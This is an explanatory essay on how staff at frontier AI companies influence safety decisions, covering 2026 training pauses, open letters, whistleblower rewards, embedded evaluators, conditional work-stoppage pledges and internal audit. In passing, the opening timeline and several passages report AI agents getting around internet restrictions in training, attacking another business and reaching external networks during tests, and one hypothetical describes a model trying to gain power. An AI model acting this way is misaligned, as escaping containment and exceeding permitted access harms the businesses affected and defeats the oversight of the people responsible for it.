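| 20–30 September | | OpenAI pauses work on its most powerful models and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | An agent in training gets around its internet restrictions |

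The published letter can hardly have caused OpenAI's pause in training in July. By 29 July, the day after the letter came out, Altman had said that the Hugging Face hack had forced the pause. PBS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some tests when they announced their incidents, while they added monitoring and other safeguards. The September pause followed another incident, 12 days after Coxon resigned.

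Nolan writes that the companies paused training "partly" because of employees' growing concern, but cites no internal evidence. A company whose agents have just attacked another business has obvious reasons to stop and investigate, even if its staff say nothing. Employees may still have affected how long the pauses lasted or what the companies did during them.

The pauses were also limited. On 28 August, a month after its chief scientist signed the letter, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra. Employees did not prevent this training, but most signatories had not asked for it to be stopped, because they wanted the means for everyone to slow down together.

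Employees more plausibly influenced Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published four days after Coxon resigned. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whether or not other companies did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither Amodei nor Altman committed his company to slowing down alone.

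But Amodei held similar views before Coxon resigned. He had signed the July letter, and his essay's title echoes the letter's. Pachocki had also written on 6 September, two days before the resignation, that he favoured voluntary steps to slow development as well as binding rules. Coxon's post probably had more effect on when Amodei published than on what he believed. A company preparing to sell shares would want to answer an accusation that had reached a huge audience. If that is why Amodei wrote when he did, Coxon influenced him through the publicity his post received rather than by withdrawing his labour.

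The planned stock market listings could have pushed the companies toward caution, because another serious incident might have frightened investors, or toward releasing better models to increase sales. Both companies also knew they would have to disclose their risks to investors, which made it harder for executives to play down the dangers in public.

The federal government slowed some releases much more directly. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. State lawmakers also took notice without being prompted by a resignation. Five days before Coxon's post, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all".

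Security incidents therefore explain the pauses better than staff pressure does, though both may have contributed. Incidents may have given executives a reason to pause, and staff may have made that reason difficult to ignore. Employees deserve more credit for their effect on public debate, because they made it harder to dismiss fear of AI as a fringe view.

### What evidence would settle it?

Dated internal messages would help most in judging whether staff pressure made a difference. It was probably unnecessary if executives had planned a pause before employees asked for one, but it probably mattered a great deal if executives had decided to continue and changed their minds after a group threatened to resign. Outsiders learned how OpenAI's staff and directors had acted in 2023 largely through testimony in a lawsuit, and a court case or congressional investigation could produce similar evidence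 about 2026.

A pause without a recent incident would also be good evidence of employees' influence, especially if staff had asked for it and executives had first refused. So would a pause that went further than an incident required. For example, a company whose agents escape during a hacking test has good reason to suspend hacking tests. If it also stopped automating AI research, as some of its staff wanted, the escape alone would not explain the decision as well.

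Comparing companies could also help. Meta's models also reached external networks during testing, but far fewer of its staff signed the letter than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. If companies with more staff pressure paused for longer after similar incidents, that would suggest staff had some influence. But with so few companies, the difference could easily come from the severity of the incidents or one chief executive's views.

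Records of resignations and rejected job offers would show whether opposition was making it harder to keep and hire researchers. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, but a company of more than 5,000 people can absorb the loss of one researcher.

### Would an agreement to slow down break antitrust law?

US competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. If OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to delay their next models, a regulator might treat the agreement as a way to avoid competing. The Irish Times reports that the companies fear this, and Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, expects a coordinated slowdown to raise antitrust problems.

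The objection does not apply to a company that decides on its own to slow down. American courts generally let competitors jointly ask the government for rules, even rules that would reduce competition. The July letter therefore carries much less legal risk than Altman's offer to slow down alongside rivals would if the companies negotiated the terms themselves. Congress could also pass a narrow exemption for safety agreements and have an agency check that companies do not use it to raise prices or keep out smaller competitors.

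### Would China take the lead?

American companies and policymakers fear that if the United States slowed down alone, Chinese developers would catch up or pull ahead. This is a serious objection to a long American pause. Chinese developers also release powerful models that anyone can download, and an agreement among American companies would not restrict those.

This objection is weaker against the letter, because the signatories asked for an international effort. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start, since other countries would probably follow them. Experts mentioned in Fortune suggest a deal like those on nuclear weapons, with limits on both sides and ways to verify them. But a government might disguise a training run as ordinary computing, and the signatories say the necessary tools do not exist,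 though developing them doesn't require anyone to slow down first.

Coxon accepted that competition is real but said staff sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. Employees are well placed to notice this attitude among their colleagues, but few can know how quickly Chinese laboratories are progressing.

### Is the alarm a form of marketing?

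Some critics dismiss such warnings as "criti-hype", meaning exaggeration that helps to sell AI. They can point out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares when their executives gave the warnings.

Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He owns OpenAI shares, so he could still benefit if alarm made the whole industry more valuable, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives would be an unlikely way to try to raise their value.

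The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that these concerns go back decades, to before OpenAI and Anthropic existed, though he acknowledged that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Researchers outside these companies have also been worried. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The fear is therefore unlikely to have originated in company marketing, though the survey does not show that the 5% estimate is accurate.

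### What about employees who disagree?

Some signatories oppose stopping AI development. One OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, welcomed coordination but promised to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever". Ball said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, signed the same letter but thinks people must coordinate a slowdown to survive. A politician who cites the signatures as support for an immediate pause would misrepresent many of the signatories.

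Employees who oppose any slowdown are harder to find in public. They have less reason to organise, because their companies are already training more powerful models. They also had no way to vote against the July letter. About 4% of the staff that Trask counted signed it, and the other 96% could include people who disagreed, were afraid to sign, or never saw it.

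## How do governance proposals make use of employees?

People who sign an open letter leave the next step to governments and executives, but other proposals give employees a more definite role. Some use what employees know, for example by paying them to report violations. Some use the company's dependence on their labour, by helping them refuse work together. Others give employees, or people they can confide in, a say in the company's decisions.

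### Using what employees know

#### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments, and none to tell civil society. They asked companies to accept four principles:

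1. The company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns about risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

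OpenAI told the New York Times that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Google declined to comment. No frontier AI company appears to have accepted all four principles since, though some have moved towards the first two. OpenAI dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers shortly before the letter, and Anthropic later exempted safety concerns from its own clauses. Both companies accept anonymous reports, but these go to the company, whereas the signatories wanted regulators and outside experts to receive them too.

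The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because someone has to decide when a process has failed. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, one of the signatories, imagines a company that promises to answer concerns within 30 days. An employee waits 30 days, hears nothing, and then talks to a reporter while revealing as little confidential information as possible. Most people would say that this process had failed. But if the company replied on day 29 that it had looked into the matter and saw no problem, the two sides would disagree about whether the employee was free to speak.

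An independent organisation could settle such disputes. Saunders suggests that it might announce, without giving details, that it had received several confidential concerns about an issue and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. The public would get a warning from someone who had seen the evidence, and nobody would have to publish dangerous material. This depends on finding an organisation that both employees and companies trust with secrets.

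#### Confidential advice

Employees often don't know whether what they have seen is serious. AIWI's *Third Opinion* lets them ask outside experts without making a disclosure. The employee submits a question through Tor, software that hides a user's location, and leaves out anything confidential or identifying. AIWI's staff help refine the question and find experts with no ties to the employee's company. The staff then relay answers and follow-up questions, and delete everything after 21 days without activity. *Launching Third Opinion* says the service is free and stresses that it is not a whistleblowing channel.

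The evaluator in the earlier invented example, whose colleagues stopped a biological weapons test after 100 of 400 attempts, could have used this service. The evaluator might ask how many failures in a row would rule out a 1% success rate. A statistician would answer about 300 for 95% confidence, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 5%. The evaluator would then know that 100 attempts were too few, without having revealed the company or the test.

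However, AIWI warns that answers can take several weeks, and the evaluator had nine days. Experts who see only a general question also can't judge whether the company's other safeguards make up for a short test. AIWI doesn't guarantee that it will find an expert, that the expert will be right, or that the employee will stay anonymous.

Psst.org, another support service, addresses employees' fear of being the only one to speak up. It stores an employee's concern in an encrypted safe and looks for matching concerns from colleagues at the same organisation. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic call such an arrangement an information escrow. GIJN, a network of investigative journalism organisations, reports that Psst.org received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, including 55 people who used a test version of the safe. With so few users, two people from the same AI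 team would seldom report the same problem.

#### Paying for reports

When a person's information leads to penalties above $1 million, the SEC, the American investment regulator, pays them between 10% and 30% of the money collected. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2016 case in which three whistleblowers revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. The bank paid a $415 million settlement, and the whistleblowers received $83 million, or 20%.

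A similar office for AI could make it easier to enforce rules that companies would otherwise break in private. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) recommends one, and suggests paying whistleblowers more than 30% if penalties are low, because AI staff may be giving up very lucrative careers. The whistleblower had a moral motive in at least 87% of the paper's cases, which date from 1978 to 2020, and a financial motive in only 27%.

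These figures are weak evidence about whether money motivates whistleblowers, because only four of the 30 used a process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker also chose their cases from lists of well-known whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded, so the sample can't show how many people stayed silent but would have spoken for a reward. Employers retaliated in at least 57% of the cases, which is a good reason to compensate whistleblowers whatever their motives.

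A whistleblower reward set as a percentage of the penalty is only large if the penalty is large. Under California's SB 53, 30% of the maximum penalty for one violation would be $300,000. Anthropic's employees held an average of about $44 million in shares when the company listed. Replacing all of that with a 30% reward would require a penalty of about $147 million, which is less than a day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Most whistleblowers would lose only their unvested shares, so a smaller penalty might be enough. But if legislators copied the SEC's percentages without raising the penalties, the reward would matter to few senior researchers.

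Rewards of this kind also do not help an employee who fears that a lawful release would be dangerous, because such a release brings no penalty. A government could pay a fixed sum for useful warnings about lawful dangers, but officials would have to decide which warnings were useful without a law to judge them by.

Paying for tips attracts weak reports as well as strong ones. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid 47 people. This shows how much sorting the office has to do, though it doesn't give a success rate, because awards come years after the tips that earned them. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm unless they succeed. If an office often punished innocent companies, companies would have less reason to obey the rules. An office handling AI tips would need experts who can tell a real danger from a misunderstanding, and AI companies want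 to hire the same people.

#### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This would help employees mainly by letting them reveal a problem without accusing anyone. If an evaluator asked how many attempts the biological weapons test had included, an employee would answer "100" in an ordinary conversation.

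Other industries have long used this method. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and normally moves them after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. In a cautionary case from banking, Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had placed inside Goldman Sachs, said her managers pressed her in 2012 to soften a finding about the bank's conflicts of interest and dismissed her when she refused. The New York Fed denied that this was the reason, and a court threw out her lawsuit without deciding what had happened.

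Staff also need to know what they may tell an evaluator. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, although communicating with METR was part of his job. A company that gives evaluators access should state in writing that any employee may discuss safety with them without a manager present.

Outside evaluators need protection too. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a company can cut off testers who find something inconvenient by suspending their accounts or invoking its terms of service. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the federal bill could leave contracted evaluators unprotected. A company that chooses, pays and can remove its evaluators has much the same power over them as over its staff. A regulator could avoid this by appointing the evaluators and charging the company for their work.

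#### Checking international agreements

If the United States and China agreed that nobody would release a very powerful model before testing it for severe risks, each government would worry that the other was cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check. Some use security features in AI chips or devices attached to them, but these need years of development. The others rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that countries could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews within a year.

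In Baker and colleagues' proposal, employees could confidentially read some of what their employer had declared to inspectors. They would also meet inspectors regularly in person, so a government couldn't stop a report just by blocking messages. Because their colleagues would attend such meetings too, going to one wouldn't single out an employee who had a violation to report. Inspectors would ask only about an agreed list of subjects, to protect trade secrets.

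Whether employees are likely to report a violation depends on how many of them know about it. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that companies listed for earlier models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If 287 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94%. With 20 carefully chosen people, it is only 18%. If a government frightens all 287 so much that each has only a 0.1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report falls to 25%. Wasil and colleagues list secrecy and a small organisation as the ways to evade detection through employee reports.

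People who report their own government may need to leave the country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that countries may need an additional agreement to make AI whistleblowing grounds for asylum.

Such interviews proved difficult in Iraq. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private or abroad, and to take their families out of the country. Many scientists refused to speak without a witness or a tape recorder, and the inspectors took no scientists abroad before the 2003 invasion. The scientists' denials were largely true, since Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons, but the scientists were frightened and could not convince governments that already suspected a lie.

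### Using employees' labour

Employees who would stop work over a safety problem may hold back because each is afraid of acting alone. A conditional pledge addresses this by binding staff only if enough colleagues also sign. Those who sign promise to stop work or resign if the company crosses a stated line. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff could organise a pledge like this, though none at a frontier AI company appears to be public.

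#### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has 50 people preparing its next model. Thirty of them want the company to finish a dangerous-capability test before the release, and each would give up $1 million to make that happen. If at least 20 stop work, the company finishes the test, and each person who stopped loses $100,000 in pay. If fewer than 20 stop, the company dismisses them, and each loses $3 million.

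To one of the 30 researchers deciding whether to join a walkout, a successful walkout would be worth $900,000 compared with nobody acting, and a failed one would cost $3 million. The researcher needs to be at least 77% sure of success for joining to be worthwhile, since 0.77 × $0.9 million is roughly 0.23 × $3 million. At 50%, joining has an expected cost of $1.05 million. All 30 may want a walkout to succeed and still not join, because each doubts that the others will.

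Now suppose the researchers can sign a pledge that binds them only once 20 people have signed, so nobody has to trust colleagues to go first. A lawyer outside the company keeps the names secret until the 20th signature. If only 12 sign, nobody stops work or loses anything. If 20 sign, they all stop together and win. A researcher who sees a 50% chance of reaching 20 signatures expects to gain $450,000 by signing, and signing does no harm even if the chance is only 5%.

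This assumes that everyone who signs will keep the promise. Suppose each signatory has a 90% chance of keeping it. If 20 have signed, the chance that all 20 stop work is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If the pledge takes effect only at 25 signatures, up to five can drop out, and the chance that at least 20 stop work rises to 97%. Organisers should therefore set the threshold well above the number they need.

A vague trigger undoes this. Suppose 25 people have promised to stop work "if the company acts recklessly", and the company then cuts the test short. Some think this is reckless, and others think the shorter test was good enough. If each independently has a 60% chance of judging it reckless and stopping work, about 15 will stop, and the chance that at least 20 will is only 3%. Signatories can foresee this, so even those who are sure the company was reckless have good reason to stay at work.

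| Signatures | Trigger | Chance that each signatory stops work | Chance that at least 20 stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Clear | 90% | 12% |
| 25 | Clear | 90% | 97% |
| 25 | Vague | 60% | 3% |

A better trigger would be the company releasing a model without finishing every test listed in a specific, dated version of its safety framework. If the version weren't fixed, the company could rewrite the framework first. The signatories could also name a few trusted outsiders to decide within two days whether the trigger had been met. Most staff can't see the test records, so they would need someone such as an embedded evaluator to tell them whether the company had finished the tests.

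#### How a pledge could fail

People don't always keep such promises. In the Free State Project, libertarians pledged to move to New Hampshire within five years of the pledge reaching 20,000 signatures. It reached that number in 2016, and five years later most signatories had not moved. Stopping work for a week is easier than moving house, but researchers with unvested shares might also back out.

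A threshold also doesn't remove the temptation to let others take the risk. If 28 colleagues have probably signed already, one more signature adds little, and a researcher who doesn't sign still gets the completed test without losing any pay. The temptation is weaker when barely enough people are willing to sign, because each signature may then decide whether the threshold is met.

If the company does not give in, it may lose its most cautious staff and carry on with the rest. A pledge to stop work for a limited time avoids some of this damage, although American law gives little protection to people who refuse only part of their work. The number of people needed could also change quickly as AI takes over more of the work, so signatories would have to review it every few months.

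The method works equally well for causes other than safety. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together to get Sam Altman reinstated. People who help employees organise can't assume that the employees will always ask for more safety.

### Giving employees a share in decisions

#### Directors chosen by staff

In Germany, employees elect half of the supervisory board of companies with more than 2,000 staff, though the chair, who is normally a shareholder representative, can break a tie. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared German companies founded just before and just after a change in the law on employee directors. It found that employee directors had little effect on wages and that companies with them invested more. Employee directors therefore don't seem to ruin companies, but they may not change them much.

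Employee representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company's engineers were installing software to cheat emissions tests. Having votes on the board did not give the representatives the engineers' knowledge.

At a frontier AI company, a director elected by staff could take a concern such as an evaluator's straight to the board. But the director would have to keep board discussions confidential, and American company law would require them to serve the company and its shareholders, not just the staff who elected them. Staff also hold a lot of shares, which could affect whom they elect. If OpenAI's employees had elected a director in November 2023, they would probably have chosen someone who wanted Sam Altman back.

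Safety and security staff could elect the director instead. They would be more likely to pick someone who cares about test results, but managers hire those teams and could gradually change who votes. Either way, one director can't outvote the rest of the board, so the seat would be most useful with the power to call a board meeting and see any safety record.

#### Independent ethics bodies

The DeepMind staff who want a union have also asked for an independent ethics body. DeepMind's founders thought they had secured one when they sold the company to Google in 2014. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, Facebook had offered a deal that would have left them with twice as much money, but Mark Zuckerberg refused a contract term that would have put DeepMind's technology under an independent ethics board. Google agreed to such a board for any artificial general intelligence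 DeepMind built, and agreed that armed forces would never use DeepMind's technology.

The ethics board met in 2015 and never again. In 2017 the founders tried to break away from Google. Google responded by raising their pay and that of their staff, and they stayed. The restriction on military use lasted about a decade.

The contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Google broke it or whether it didn't specify how often the board had to meet. Either way, the founders had the most leverage before they signed. Afterwards they would have had to sue their own employer to enforce the deal, and a pay rise made that less attractive. The board was also not very independent, since its members included Google's co-founder Larry Page.

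A new ethics body should therefore be able to call its own meetings, have money that the company can't take back, and be free to say publicly when managers ignore its advice. Meta has done part of this with its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta put $130 million into a trust to fund the board and agreed to obey its rulings on individual posts, but Meta chose which questions the board could decide. An ethics body for AI would achieve little if the company could keep model releases off its agenda.

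Employees may also reject the people a company appoints. In 2019 Google announced an outside advisory council on AI that included the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against her appointment, citing her views on transgender people and immigrants, and Google cancelled the council nine days after announcing it. Staff may have been right about the appointment, but Google was left without a council. Letting staff choose some members from the start would make a similar outcome less likely.

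#### Internal audit

An internal audit team checks whether a company's ways of managing risk work, and reports to the board rather than to the executives whose work it checks. Large companies usually have such a team for their accounts and financial controls. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI companies should use one for the risks of their models, and found no public sign that they were doing so.

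The auditors would attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether the company was taking its safety framework seriously or treating it as a formality. They could also look for tests that nobody had thought to run. In the shortened-test example, they might compare the planned number of attempts with the actual number and tell the board that the launch summary was misleading, without the evaluator having to report anything.

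Schuett also wants internal audit to receive reports from whistleblowers. For example, an engineer who thinks a model is trying to gain power, and whose boss has threatened to fire them, could go to the auditors, who don't answer to that boss. Sensitive details would stay inside the company. The auditors could take the case to the board, which can order managers to act.

This would remove some of the obstacles that keep concerns from reaching the board, but Schuett acknowledges that it has weaknesses. Audits slow people down and annoy them. Executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, so early teams might miss serious problems or object to harmless ones.

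*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses how to balance independence with information security when choosing auditors. Permanent staff are easier to trust with secrets, but their careers and the value of their shares depend on the company. An outside firm has less to lose from a blunt report, though it may want the company to hire it again. A mixed team seems sensible, with the outsiders reporting separately to the board. None of these arrangements helps if the directors go ahead despite a clear warning.

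### What relying on employees costs

Every extra person who sees a company's secrets is someone a foreign government could bribe, threaten or hack. Internal audit adds the fewest people. Embedded evaluators and international inspectors add more, and create new places where sensitive records could leak. Proposals that let employees speak to the press carry the greatest risk, because nobody can check a document before it becomes public. A company can reduce the danger by letting evaluators read test records only on its own computers.

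Staff may also become less candid with each other. A researcher who knows that any colleague could earn millions by reporting a violation may stop putting doubts in writing, and the company would lose early warnings. The SEC reduces this problem by treating a tip as if it arrived on the day the employee first told the company, provided the employee contacts the SEC within 120 days. It can also pay more to people who used the company's own process. An AI rewards office could copy both rules, with a much shorter deadline for contacting the office when a launch is days away.

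False alarms do little harm if someone checks them before any work stops. An auditor can find out in an afternoon whether a test had 100 attempts or 400. But if employees stop work over an unchecked report, a mistake could halt a whole team for weeks and make colleagues less willing to act on the next report. This is another reason to have outsiders confirm the facts before a pledge takes effect.

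Automation would weaken employees' pledges sooner than their reporting, because reporting needs only one person with access to the records. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would still lead the companies, run the data centres and oversee the systems even if AI did all the engineering. They also suggest that an agreement could require AI systems that do engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A company could remove that behaviour, but the people who removed it would know about the violation and could report it themselves.

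Employees may need the leverage of being hard to replace to get board seats, ethics bodies and internal audit, but these arrangements don't depend on that leverage once they exist. DeepMind's founders had that kind of leverage in 2014 and used it to get a promise they could not easily enforce. While the company still needs them, employees who want a lasting say would do better to have it written into the company's charter, with someone outside the company entitled to enforce it.
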